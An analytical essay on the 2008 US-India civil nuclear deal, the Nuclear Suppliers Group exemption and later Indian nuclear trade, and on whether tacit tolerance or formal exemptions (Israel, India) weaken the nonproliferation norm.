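The Hyde Act let American companies export equipment for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production to India only for multinational facilities in an IAEA-approved program, or for joint programs to develop a fuel cycle less useful for making weapons. The president also had to report to Congress every year on whether American cooperation was helping India's weapons program, with estimates of how much uranium India mined and how fast it was making fissile material and bombs. Under Section 106, the waivers would lapse if the president determined that India had exploded another nuclear device.

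The Senate had wanted an eighth condition, that India was fully helping to contain Iran's nuclear program. The final text reduced this to a subject for the annual report.

### The 123 agreement

On 27 July 2007 the two governments announced that they had agreed on the text of their "123 agreement," named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one. It set the terms for trade without obliging either side to buy or sell anything. It also gave India advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, provided that India built a new, IAEA-safeguarded plant for the purpose and the two countries agreed on procedures.

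India had lost its American fuel supply for Tarapur after 1980, and the new agreement contained several assurances about fuel. The United States would help India negotiate a fuel agreement with the IAEA and would support a strategic reserve to guard against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies were disrupted, the two governments would convene friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom to restore them. These terms were hard to reconcile with the Hyde Act. Under the act's policy statements, any reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements," and the United States should try to stop other countries from supplying India if it cut off its own exports.

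The agreement did not mention nuclear tests. Either side could terminate it on a year's notice, and could stop cooperating sooner if consultations failed to settle the problem. In those consultations, the two governments would consider whether the problem had arisen from a changed security environment or from "similar actions by other States." India could use this wording to defend a test that followed one by Pakistan or China. The United States could still end cooperation whatever the outcome, and could demand its exports back if it gave notice before the agreement expired.

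Because the agreement did not mention testing, each government could describe it differently at home. A spokesperson for India's ruling Congress party indicated that the fuel reserve would keep reactors running even if other countries cut off supplies after an Indian test. But in January 2008 the State Department wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the fuel assurances were not meant "to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test."

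The administration had asked the committee to keep these answers confidential. Its chairman, Howard Berman, released them on 2 September 2008, and Singh's opponents accused his government of misleading them, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Concerns as US-India Nuclear Deal Goes Through* (2008). The United States and Israel had also left a disputed term unresolved in their letters on the Phantom sale. But the Indian agreement needed a vote in Congress, so American legislators could demand an interpretation and publish it.

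### The IAEA and the reluctant suppliers

The IAEA safeguards agreement came close to bringing down Singh's government. Indian law did not require a parliamentary vote on it, but the government depended on Communist and other left-wing parties, which feared that the deal would draw India into an alliance with the United States. In November 2007 the parties allowed talks with the IAEA to begin, on the understanding that a joint committee would see the resulting text. In July 2008 the government had the text sent to the IAEA's board without showing it to the committee. Four parties withdrew their support, but the government survived a confidence vote on 22 July.

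The IAEA's board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August, although Pakistan had warned that it would set a precedent for other states with weapons programs outside the NPT. The agreement was a single framework to which India could add sites over time. Its preamble allowed India to take "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped, but did not define them. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a leading critic of the deal, asked whether that meant India could end inspections if it lost its fuel after a nuclear test. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that the agreement's specific termination clauses overrode its general language.

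The NSG was harder to persuade. The United States had circulated a draft exemption in March 2006 that let a member sell to India only if that member was satisfied that India was still meeting its nonproliferation and safeguards commitments. The draft submitted in August 2008 merely called on members to consult one another. When the group met on 21 and 22 August, its members proposed about 50 amendments, according to New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff.

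Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the opposition to the exemption. The critics wanted nuclear trade with India to end if it conducted another nuclear test, and they wanted an explicit ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. India rejected both demands and insisted on a "clean" exemption. The meeting ended without a decision, and the group reconvened on 4 September.

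Rice lobbied foreign officials by telephone during the September talks. Disarmament Diplomacy, drawing largely on the Arms Control Association's reports, says some governments also heard from their own nuclear companies, which hoped to sell to India. The United States persuaded members not to insist on a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales, partly by pointing to separate NSG negotiations in which one proposed criterion would limit such sales to NPT members. A state that wanted the ban could therefore accept the exemption and hope to get it later.

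The reluctant governments settled for a public assurance on nuclear testing, which they could cite but which did not bind India any further. On 5 September, India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, declared that India remained committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing." A day earlier, a spokesperson for India's Congress party had said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its national interest required. Several governments described Mukherjee's statement as decisive in their agreeing to the exemption, but the Congressional Research Service found no new commitment in it.

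Austria, Ireland and New Zealand reportedly held out longest. One diplomat told Reuters that there was "complete silence in the room" when the group agreed on 6 September, and that many members felt the Americans had pressured them. Some put their own interpretations on record. New Zealand expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Ireland understood that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology. Neither interpretation became part of the decision.

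### What the NSG decision changed

Germany chaired the NSG that year and sent the decision to the IAEA, which published it in INFCIRC/734, *Communication dated 10 September 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of Germany* (2008). The operative clause begins by setting aside paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the guidelines for nuclear exports.

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007) contains the guidelines then in force. Paragraph 4(a) sets out the full-scope safeguards rule, and the next two subparagraphs set out its exceptions. Setting aside all three allowed NSG members to sell nuclear items to India "for peaceful purposes and for use in IAEA safeguarded civil nuclear facilities." A parallel clause did the same for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and industrial uses.

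All the other guidelines still applied. For example, suppliers had to obtain India's assurance that it would not use their exports in a nuclear explosive, and they could authorize a sale only if satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation. Each government made that judgment for itself and could set stricter conditions or refuse to sell, because the decision permitted trade without requiring it.

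The group treated India's promises more loosely than Congress did. Members "have taken note of steps that India has voluntarily taken," including the separation plan and the test moratorium, and the new policy is "based on" those commitments. But the decision does not provide for the exemption to lapse if India abandons one of them.

| | Hyde Act | NSG decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set aside | Full-scope safeguards for the agreement and for export licenses; the cutoff for India's past tests and continuing weapons work | Full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply |
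| India's commitments | The president must determine that India has taken specified steps before he can use the waivers | Members take note of India's steps and base their policy on them |
| Enrichment and reprocessing exports | Prohibited, except to certain multinational facilities and joint programs | Permitted, but suppliers should exercise restraint |
| Another Indian test | The waivers lapse once the president determines that India has tested | Any member can call a meeting; a collective cutoff needs consensus |
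| Reporting | Annual public report to Congress, with a classified annex if needed | Members notify one another of approved transfers |

The two texts differ most over a future Indian nuclear test. Under the Hyde Act, a president who wanted trade to continue would have to use the older waiver powers in the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress could pass a law to stop him. Under the NSG decision, one or more members can call a meeting if they think "circumstances have arisen which require consultations." The members would then follow paragraph 16 of the guidelines, which specifically mentions nuclear explosions and lists an end to nuclear transfers as one possible response.

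But the members would have to agree on that response, so any one of them can now block a collective decision to cut India off, just as any one could have blocked the exemption in 2008. If that happened, other governments could still stop their own sales.

### The final votes in Congress

The 123 agreement still needed Congress's approval. Bush submitted it on 10 September and certified that India had met the Hyde Act's conditions. One part of that certification was doubtful, because the act required India to have filed a declaration of its civilian sites with the IAEA, and on 18 September an IAEA spokeswoman said India had "not yet" done so. A State Department official argued that the separation plan India had given the agency in July satisfied the act, although it was not the declaration that the safeguards agreement required.

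Congress waived its own 30-day waiting period. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 15 to 4 against an amendment that would have delayed the agreement until the NSG banned enrichment and reprocessing exports to states outside the NPT. Berman supported the bill after Rice promised him that the United States would make such a ban its "highest priority" at the next NSG meeting. The House passed the bill 298 to 117 on 27 September, after barely an hour of debate.

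In the Senate, Byron Dorgan and Jeff Bingaman proposed an amendment stating that the United States would end nuclear trade if India tested a nuclear weapon. Supporters of the bill thought the amendment was unnecessary. "If India resumes testing, the 123 agreement is over," said Senator Richard Lugar. The Senate rejected the amendment by voice vote and passed the bill 86 to 13 on 1 October.

Bush signed the *United States-India Nuclear Cooperation Approval and Nonproliferation Enhancement Act* (2008) on 8 October. In it, Congress approved the agreement and addressed the conflict over its meaning. The agreement could not override the Hyde Act, and the United States would interpret its terms as the administration had explained them to Congress before 20 September. In Berman's view, those explanations included the State Department's answers on testing. Congress also repeated that if American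 law ended exports to India, the United States would try to prevent other countries from supplying it.

The approval act also required Bush to certify, before the agreement could take effect, that it was consistent with the American obligation under Article I of the NPT not to help India make nuclear weapons. He did so on 20 October, according to the copy of the US Code on PocketLaw. Under the act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not issue export licenses until India's safeguards agreement was in force and India had filed its declaration with the IAEA.

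These provisions settled how the United States interpreted the agreement but did not bind India to that interpretation. In his *Statement on Signing the United States-India Nuclear Cooperation Approval and Nonproliferation Enhancement Act*, Bush reassured India that the legislation had not changed the fuel commitments in the agreement. He had already told Congress that those commitments were political and not legally binding.

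### What India gained and did not gain

The exemption allowed NSG members to sell India reactors, uranium and other nuclear goods for sites under IAEA safeguards, while India kept its weapons and left its military sites closed to inspectors. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called this the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream." However, the exemption did not oblige any government to supply India, and it did not apply to Israel or Pakistan.

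The NSG and Congress both wrote exceptions for India while continuing to treat it as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. In the 2005 statement, Singh had claimed the same benefits for India as "other leading countries with advanced nuclear technology," a description that avoids the treaty's categories.

India also did not join the NSG. Under the 2008 decision, the group's chair was to consult India about changes to the guidelines, but India had no vote on them. Indian officials had hesitated to adhere to the guidelines because the members could change them afterward. India applied for membership in 2016, but admission requires consensus, and India remains outside. China has led the opposition, arguing that members should belong to the NPT.

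### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

In June 2011 the NSG changed its guidelines in the way India had feared. The 2008 exemption had left sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology "subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the Guidelines." Under paragraph 6 at that time, suppliers were to exercise restraint and encourage multinational plants, while paragraph 7 restricted the production of uranium enriched above 20 percent. Neither paragraph required the buyer to belong to the NPT, so under the NSG's rules a supplier could in principle have sold India an enrichment plant.

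The members rewrote both paragraphs. The new text, which the Turkish research center EDAM (2012) reproduces, begins with a broader policy of restraint. It then provides that a supplier should authorize a sale only if the buyer is a party to the NPT in full compliance with it and has full-scope safeguards. India could meet neither criterion without giving up its weapons.

The group could do this without reopening the exemption because the 2008 decision refers to the guidelines "as revised." India's access therefore depended partly on rules that others could rewrite. Indian officials saw the change as a partial reversal because they believed they had won a clean exemption allowing "full" civil nuclear cooperation, the term Mukherjee used in his statement on the NSG decision (2008). The NSG was again treating NPT members differently from everyone else, a distinction India had called discriminatory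 since the 1960s.

India lost little actual trade. It already had enrichment and reprocessing plants, the Hyde Act barred most American sales in both areas, and the French ambassador had said in September 2008 that France's new agreement with India covered neither. The reluctant suppliers had accepted the exemption partly because they expected such a rule. The change did not affect reactors or uranium, which India needed most.

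### India's nuclear trade since 2008

France signed a cooperation agreement with India on 30 September 2008, before Congress had finished voting, and many other suppliers followed. American companies had sold nothing by early 2011, although their government had done most of the work to secure the exemption. The Congressional Research Service attributed their reluctance mainly to an Indian law of August 2010 on liability for nuclear accidents. That law let a plant's operator seek compensation from its suppliers if faulty equipment caused an accident, a risk that suppliers in most countries do not face.

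India replaced that law in December 2025 with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The new act allowed private companies to operate nuclear power plants and removed the special right to recover damages from suppliers of defective equipment. This addressed American companies' main complaint, though they still have to agree on prices and financing with Indian buyers.

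The United States had meanwhile eased some of its restrictions. In January 2025 the Commerce Department removed three Indian nuclear organizations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, from its list of foreign organizations to which exports require a special license. In March the Energy Department authorized Holtec, an American manufacturer of small reactors, to share its technology with private Indian companies. The NSG waiver had made such cooperation possible 17 years earlier, but national export controls and India's liability law had continued to hold it back.

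Uranium has been easier to trade than reactors. In March 2026 India concluded a new long-term contract for Canadian uranium. Canada supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear explosion, but it can now sell India fuel for safeguarded power plants without asking India to open its weapons sites to inspectors.

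## How could silence or a written exception weaken a rule?

The United States let Israel and India keep nuclear weapons while urging other countries to do without them. Either arrangement could weaken the nonproliferation norm, the shared expectation that states without nuclear weapons will not acquire them and that others will not help them do so. Governments apply this norm even to states that never signed the NPT. *Norms* (Dal Mastio and Panizza, 2026) argues that actors follow a norm when they expect others to follow it and to approve of those who do. An exception can change what governments expect of one another, even if the wording of the rule stays the same.

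### Six differences between the two routes

| | Tacit tolerance | Formal exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Neither government announces or confirms it | The text is public |
| Who decides | A few leaders, who can bypass their own officials | A legislature or a group of states, under its own procedures |
| Reasons | None in public | Stated, so others can dispute them |
| Precedent | Other states can imitate it but have nothing to cite | Other states can cite it if their case is similar |
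| What the beneficiary owes | Mainly discretion | Published commitments |
| How it ends | One side speaks or acts openly | Through written terms, if the drafters included any |

Publishing the reason for an exception helps other states claim the same treatment, but it also limits which states can do so. If exporters exempt a state because it has never passed on nuclear technology, other states with clean records can ask for the same exemption, and states without clean records know why they cannot. When an exception is hidden, other states have no text to cite. But a government that finds out about it will infer its own reason, perhaps that friends of the United States may do as they like, and that reason could cover far more states than the real one.

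A published exemption can still be hard to end, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision on India has no clause that would make it lapse. An American president could end the silence about Israel's nuclear program with one sentence, but he would also be admitting that his predecessors had kept it.

Actual arrangements can combine features of both routes, as Ralph Earle's plan for a secret exchange of letters with Israel would have done.

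Silence and a written exception both leave the general rule unchanged, whereas an amendment changes it. When a treaty's members move a cutoff date or add a category, conduct that used to break the rule complies with it for every state the change covers. A rule can also contain general exceptions from the start. The 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) discuss in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, allowed aboriginal subsistence hunting and whaling for science. India's exemption, by contrast, applied to one named country.

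A rule can also lapse without anyone deciding that it should. It stays on paper, but breaches become common and other states stop calling them breaches. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann treat this as the sign of an eroding norm. Tacit tolerance differs from a lapse because a government that quietly tolerates one state still enforces the rule against others and expects something from the state it tolerates. The two can look alike from outside because a breach goes unanswered.

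### The case for silence

Scholars of international institutions have usually assumed that exposing violations strengthens a rule. Exposure shames the violator, helps other states organize punishment and reassures those that comply. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposure can also weaken a rule in two ways.

Exposing violations raises the known rate of noncompliance. A government that learns how many others have broken a rule may conclude that those states care less about the rule than it had thought, and that breaking it would do little harm to its own reputation. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism. They take it from mid-century sociologists, two of whom wrote that a system of norms "may suffer more from knowledge of violations than from the violations themselves." The effect should be strongest when a norm is new and few states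 visibly follow it.

When a weapons program is exposed, the violator's neighbors and enemies may also feel threatened and start programs of their own in self-defense. This threat mechanism affects fewer states than pessimism does, but it gives them a more urgent reason to act.

Carnegie and Carson model the argument as a game between three states. State A decides whether to build weapons. An enforcer sees what A has done, but state B does not. If A has started a program, the enforcer can publish the evidence, and A must then give up the program or accept punishment. The enforcer can instead hide the evidence, which leaves it slightly worse off. B then decides whether to build its own weapons.

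In simplified notation, B gains *b* from having weapons and a further *d* if A has them too, since B can then defend itself. B also gains Ω for each state that complies, including itself. If B knows A is unarmed, B stays unarmed when Ω is greater than *b*. If B knows A is armed, B arms when *b* + *d* is greater than Ω. Exposure therefore changes B's decision only when Ω lies between *b* and *b* + *d*.

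When the enforcer stays silent, B has to guess. Let *r* be the probability B assigns to A being secretly armed. Rearranging Carnegie and Carson's condition, B refrains if

*r* < (Ω − *b*) / *d*.

With *b* = 2, Ω = 3 and *d* = 4, for example, B refrains from arming as long as it thinks the chance of a secret arsenal is below one in four. The enforcer should therefore hide A's program if it cannot make A give the program up and if B would arm if it knew about the program but not if it only suspected it. Otherwise, the enforcer should publish.

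In this model, silence can work without keeping B ignorant, as long as it keeps B's suspicion below a certain level. It stops working when suspicion rises above that level, even if nobody confirms anything.

The equations support the threat mechanism better than the pessimism mechanism. Carnegie and Carson assume for simplicity that B gains the same amount from each complying state, however many others comply, so B responds to A's weapons only through *d*, the value of self-defense. The claim that states grow pessimistic as violations accumulate rests on the sociology and the historical documents.

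### The evidence from thirteen programs

Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on how the United States handled 13 clandestine nuclear weapons programs after 1967, relying heavily on declassified intelligence. For each program, they asked whether American officials expected it to stop under pressure and whether they feared that other states would react by starting their own. They rated the risk of a reaction as high if officials expected more than one state to respond, or if the program fell mainly in the norm's fragile first decade.

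The United States hid what it knew about the nuclear programs of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In all five cases, officials saw little chance of stopping the program and a high risk of reaction. The United States publicized the other eight programs, which lacked one or both of those conditions. Every case fits the theory, although Carnegie and Carson concede that other motives could also explain the silence about Pakistan.

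South Korea contrasts with Israel. In 1975 American officials concluded that South Korea was moving toward a bomb, and they feared the effect on Japan and North Korea. But they expected pressure to work because South Korea depended on American protection, trade and loans. They quietly told potential suppliers and leaked the story to the press. South Korea suspended talks on a reprocessing plant in January 1976 and its whole weapons program that December. The United States also exposed Brazil's program, even though officials did not expect pressure to work there. In that case, only Argentina seemed likely to react.

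Officials also described the two mechanisms. A February 1969 State Department planning memorandum warned that if Israel's capability became known, other capable countries would be more likely to choose nuclear weapons and less likely to sign the NPT. A 1975 CIA study recommended delaying new states' nuclear debuts, arguing that if these states kept their status ambiguous, others would be reacting to "the suspicion rather than the demonstrated certainty." A 1985 intelligence assessment judged that the norm might become psychologically harder to breach the longer it remained "overtly unbroken."

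Carnegie and Carson reject the alternative explanation that the United States hid nuclear programs to protect its friends, because Iraq and India were not allies. They also reject the idea that it hid programs to avoid looking weak, because it publicized Brazil's and Argentina's without expecting to stop them.

These documents are good evidence of what American officials believed but much weaker evidence that the officials were right, because nobody observed the new weapons programs that exposure was supposed to set off. The coding also counts confidential briefings to other governments as "publicity," so the South Korean case shows only that telling selected governments can work, not that a public announcement can. India is an awkward example of concealment because it announced its 1974 explosion to the world. The United States may have hidden other information afterward, but India's ability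 to set off a nuclear device was already public.

### Does Israel fit the theory?

Carnegie and Carson count Israel's nuclear program as a violation even though Israel broke no treaty. They define a violation as any pursuit of nuclear weapons by a country other than the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognizes, reasoning that governments treated the ban on new arsenals as universal.

The legal point hardly matters for the threat mechanism, because an Israeli bomb would have alarmed Egypt just as much whether or not Israel had signed the NPT. The pessimism mechanism fits the case less well. A government that learned of the bomb in 1969 would have seen that a capable state could stay outside the treaty, arm itself and keep American support. That might well have discouraged it from signing, as the State Department feared. But the discovery would not have shown that treaty members were cheating,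 since the treaty was not yet in force, and it would have been little guide to whether those who did sign would keep their word.

The case is a weaker fit for the other condition, that pressure would fail. In the model, chance determines how severely the enforcer can punish. In 1969, Nixon himself limited the pressure on Israel by refusing to use the Phantom sale, the main US leverage. Kissinger's view that the United States had no way to make Israel destroy its weapons came from the same White House that had made this choice. Israel is therefore a good example of a government hiding another country's program that it did not expect to stop, though it might have been able to.

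Strictly speaking, the secret did not last long. In July 1970, less than ten months after Nixon met Meir, the New York Times reported that the United States assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. Carnegie and Carson found no sign that the administration had authorized the leak. Officials had expected some leaks but hoped enough doubt would remain to delay other countries' weapons by at least five to ten years.

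### A toy example with ten states

This invented example isolates the pessimism mechanism. Ten states are watching how many others are known to have built nuclear weapons. Each state abandons restraint when that number reaches its threshold, and does so openly. The thresholds run from 1 to 10.

Suppose one outside state builds weapons and everyone learns of it. The state with threshold 1 then builds its own, making two known proliferators, so the state with threshold 2 follows, and so on until all ten have weapons. If the outside state's weapons stay hidden, the number of known proliferators remains at zero and none of the ten builds weapons.

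If the lowest threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other nine stay the same, one known proliferator no longer meets any state's threshold. Disclosure then does no harm, so a small change in one state's attitude removes the whole case for silence.

An open secret falls in between, and its effect depends on how states count it. If they go by what they privately believe, it has the same effect as a disclosure and all ten give way. If they go only by what governments have confirmed, it has no effect. If they count it as half a case, one open secret moves nobody, but two add up to a full case and all ten give way.

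Suppose a formally exempted state's weapons are public, but the stated reason for the exemption covers only two of the ten states. The other eight accept the reason and do not count the exempted state as a proliferator. If the two covered states have thresholds of 1 and 2, both abandon restraint, but no others follow because the next state needs three proliferators and counts only two. If the two have higher thresholds, no state abandons restraint. But if the other eight dismiss the reason as a pretext, they also count the exempted state, and all ten abandon restraint.

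| Situation | States that abandon restraint |
|---|---|
| One known proliferator, thresholds 1 to 10 | 10 |
| One hidden proliferator | 0 |
| One known proliferator, lowest threshold raised to 2 | 0 |
| One open secret, which states count in full | 10 |
| One open secret, which states count as half | 0 |
| Two open secrets, each of which states count as half | 10 |
| One exempted state, with an accepted reason that covers two others | 0 to 2 |
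| One exempted state, with a reason others dismiss | 10 |

The example shows why it is hard to predict whether silence will protect a norm, even though real governments do not have fixed thresholds and care more about a hostile neighbor's bomb than a distant country's. The outcome can depend on the most easily tempted state, whose threshold nobody can observe directly. For a formal exemption, it also depends on whether other governments believe the stated reason.

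### The case for openness

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that if governments know an enforcer sometimes hides violations, they cannot take its silence as a sign that there are none, and some may arm against programs that do not exist. The enforcer cannot solve this problem by promising to reveal everything, because it will be tempted to break the promise whenever it finds a program it cannot stop. Carnegie and Carson suggest that such worries may partly explain why governments gave the IAEA stronger powers after 1990.

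An open exception avoids this problem and can help define the rule. Its text can limit who benefits and on what conditions, and other governments can object or demand changes before it takes effect. Asking for an exception also concedes that the rule exists. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann similarly argue that the ban on torture might even grow stronger if the United States breaks it but justifies the breach as a valid exemption, or if other states condemn the breach.

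Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021), in *NPT as an antifragile system*, go further and argue that violations can improve a regime. They borrow the term "antifragile" from Nassim Taleb, who used it for systems that benefit from moderate shocks. In their account, an open violation leads other states to condemn it together, which reaffirms the norm and draws them closer. The states then debate what the norm means and write new rules to prevent another breach. The paper's two cases are India's 1974 explosion, which many governments treated as a breach of the norm, and Iraq's secret program, which became known in the 1990s.

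Smetana and O'Mahoney's argument supports publicity more than exemptions, because the benefits come from joint condemnation, and under an exemption governments no longer need to condemn. They also accept that a regime can absorb only so many shocks at once and needs time to recover between them. Still, silence makes the process harder to begin, because governments cannot easily write new rules in response to something that the leading enforcer will not discuss.

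### Hypocrisy

Silence also lets others accuse the enforcer of hypocrisy, for publicly demanding that everyone follow a rule while privately helping a friend avoid the consequences of ignoring it. A state under pressure can then answer that the enforcer does not believe in the rule either. Other governments may accept that answer and become less willing to join in sanctions.

A formal exemption attracts a related complaint, that the enforcer has one standard for its partners and another for everyone else. But the enforcer can reply by pointing to the beneficiary's commitments or explaining why the beneficiary's case is different. A government committed to silence cannot defend its exception without admitting that it made one, so it has to leave the accusation unanswered even if it has good reasons for the exception.

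Hypocrisy has some value, however. A government that hides an exception still affirms the rule in public, and other states may go on believing that open defiance would bring serious consequences. A published exemption gives up that benefit. Silence is therefore most useful when most governments are uncertain about the facts. Once they are confident of them, the hypocrisy still embarrasses the enforcer but provides much less benefit.

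### Disputes over application and validity

Whether an exception weakens a norm may depend on the kind of dispute it causes. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect disputes over application to clarify a norm and disputes over validity, which they call "justificatory" contestation, to weaken it over time. In a dispute over application, governments accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular situation or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, governments question whether the norm should bind anyone.

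Deitelhoff and Zimmermann use the responsibility to protect as their example of a dispute over application. This principle holds that states must protect their people from atrocities and that other states should step in if they fail. Critics complained that governments applied it selectively and hypocritically, but while governments argued over what it required in Libya and Syria, hardly any denied that the responsibility existed. By contrast, argument over how to apply the whaling ban turned into argument over whether it was justified, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concluded that this was undermining the ban.

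Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) tested the distinction between disputes over a norm's application and disputes over its validity in *International Norm Disputes*, using six norms, none of them nuclear. They found that disputes over application left a norm robust unless they became permanent. In the four contemporary cases, governments moved on to attacking a norm's validity when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly. In the two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered.

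On its face, a formal exemption for India raises the question of whether the full-scope safeguards rule should cover a state with India's record. If other governments conclude that India got its exemption because of its size and American lobbying, they may start to ask why the rule should bind them. Silence about Israel settles neither question. Other states can complain, but the United States never officially explains why the norm should apply differently to Israel.

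Smetana and Onderco (2019), in *Bringing the Outsiders in*, add a third kind of dispute, over how important one norm is compared with others. A government may accept that a norm is valid and applies to the case, yet decide that an alliance or a strategic partnership matters more. Much of the American reasoning about both Israel and India can be read this way, and other states could conclude that nonproliferation is a real rule with a fairly low priority.

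### How norm damage would show

Norm damage here means a lasting drop in compliance with a norm, its enforcement or its acceptance, relative to what would otherwise have happened. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's later work, as Dal Mastio and Panizza summarize it, measures a norm's strength by its acceptance in treaties and debate, other states' reactions to violations, compliance, and its incorporation into institutions. For the nonproliferation norm, the evidence would come mainly from four sources.

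**Third states' weapons decisions.** The exception would do the most serious damage if it led another state to start a weapons program. Such decisions are rare. Smetana and O'Mahoney cite a count of 31 states that were capable of building nuclear weapons. Ten of them did, only four of those after the NPT opened for signature. With so few cases, statistics will not settle much, so it is better to look for evidence that leaders had the exception in mind when they decided. Refusing to join the treaty, or keeping a weapons option open, would be a sign of milder damage.

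After an exception, exporters might sell to other states outside the treaty without requiring full-scope safeguards, or become slower to punish buyers that break their promises. The evidence that the exception had weakened the rule would be stronger if exporters cited it when they did so.

Governments could weaken the text of the rules by adding further exceptions or adopting weaker wording. Smetana and O'Mahoney offer a workable test in which a regime has adapted if it adds rules that serve its original goals or gains members, and declined if it settles for less ambitious goals or loses members. Textual evidence is biased against formal exemptions because they change a text by design. Tacit tolerance changes no text, so it will look harmless by this measure even if it does great harm.

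**What states say in treaty meetings.** Complaints are easy to find but hard to interpret, because governments have other reasons to criticize Israel, India or the United States. Distinguishing between the two kinds of dispute helps. A state that demands Israel accept the same inspections as its neighbors affirms the norm, but it would attack the norm's validity if it claimed that nobody has to obey it because Israel does not.

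These signs can conflict. A norm could lose support in speeches while exporters enforce it more strictly. Scholars have no agreed way of combining the signs, and *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that assessments of the same question vary widely depending on the concepts and theories used.

### Compared with what?

Comparing conditions before and after an exception cannot measure its effect, because other things change at the same time. Exporters tightened their rules in 1992 largely because of what they had learned about Iraq. The silence about Israel may still have done harm, since the rules might have become stricter sooner, or won wider support, without it. Similarly, a weapons program that began after an exception may have had other causes.

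Comparing hidden programs with exposed ones also cannot show that exposure would have worked on Israel. If Carnegie and Carson are right, the United States hid the programs that it thought it could not stop and that were most likely to provoke a reaction. South Korea gave up its program after exposure and Israel kept its weapons under silence, but South Korea was the easier case from the start.

Silence or a written exception should be judged against what the governments could realistically have done instead. For Israel in 1969, the alternatives were sustained American pressure, which might have failed, or an openly acknowledged Israeli bomb. A Middle East without Israeli nuclear weapons is a fair comparison only to the extent that pressure could have produced one. For India in 2005, governments could have kept refusing nuclear trade to a country that already had the bomb, or offered trade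 on stricter terms, such as an automatic cutoff after a test. *Norm Change and Contestation in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a thesis on the India deal, describes the dilemma as how to bring holdout states closer to the regime without discrediting the treaty. Leaving India outside would have kept eight of its power reactors closed to inspectors.

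## What harm did the silence about Israel do?

The silence about Israel's nuclear weapons did limited harm, judging by what would have changed if an American president had acknowledged the arsenal and kept every other policy the same. Most of the damage to treaty diplomacy came from the weapons, which alarm Israel's neighbors whatever anyone says about them, and from American protection. The United States declines to press Israel to give up the weapons and protects it when other governments try. The evidence on motives is best for Iraq, where Saddam Hussein was convinced that Israel had the bomb without needing confirmation.

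### The 1995 resolution

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in the spring of 1995 its members met in New York to decide whether to extend it. The United States wanted an indefinite extension. Egypt used the occasion to press Israel to join.

In *Middle East Peace and the NPT Extension Decision*, the Israeli scholar Steinberg (1996) describes Egypt's campaign to get Israel to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The campaign intensified in August 1994, when Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Moussa, visited Israel to demand that it sign. President Hosni Mubarak suggested at times that Egypt might leave the treaty if Israel stayed out. American officials first looked for an Israeli "gesture" that would satisfy Egypt, but by early 1995 they were pressing Egypt instead. One reportedly warned Cairo that members of Congress had talked of reviewing Egypt's $2.2 billion in annual aid. In March,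 Mubarak announced that Egypt would stay in the treaty whatever Israel did.

The quarrel had already stalled a separate set of regional arms control talks, which began after the 1991 Madrid peace conference. Robert Einhorn led the American side and later negotiated the 1995 resolution. In *Oral History Interview with Robert Einhorn* (Onderco, 2017), he recalls that Egypt wanted to discuss Israel's nuclear program directly, Israel wanted to begin with confidence-building measures, and the talks collapsed. Israel's silence may have contributed, since a government cannot easily negotiate limits on weapons it does not admit to having. But Israel's stated objection was that regional peace agreements had to come first, and it could have taken the same position even if it had declared its weapons.

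On 9 May 1995, two days before the decision on extending the NPT, Egypt and 13 other Arab states proposed a resolution that named Israel and called on it to accept the treaty and inspections immediately. President Clinton telephoned Mubarak, and most of the co-sponsors backed away under American pressure. At one point diplomats considered naming Israel alongside Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which had not joined the treaty either. Those two governments objected, reportedly because they did not want to appear on a list with Israel.

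The American delegation then wrote a replacement that named no country. It endorsed the peace process and called for practical steps toward a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also called on all states in the region "without exception" to join the NPT and accept inspections, according to JTA's *Israel Applauds U.N. Decision to Extend Nuclear NPT Forever*. The conference adopted it on 11 May. According to a background paper by the United Nations (2015), its sponsors were Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the three depositaries that keep the treaty's official documents.

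Arab states maintain that they agreed to the indefinite extension because of this resolution, according to *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference Adopts Resolution Middle East*, a timeline entry from the UN disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Einhorn disputed this. Extension required only a majority of the parties, and he said that the United States had secured one before the delegations arrived. He thought the resolution was essential only to extending the treaty without a vote. More than 100 of the roughly 175 states taking part co-sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, which supports his account. But a divided vote would have weakened the treaty's authority, so the Arab states did have bargaining power.

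The sponsorship mattered more than the Americans had expected. Einhorn was unhappy that a colleague had agreed to it without consulting him, because he foresaw that Egypt would hold the three depositaries responsible for carrying out the resolution, as it did for the next twenty years.

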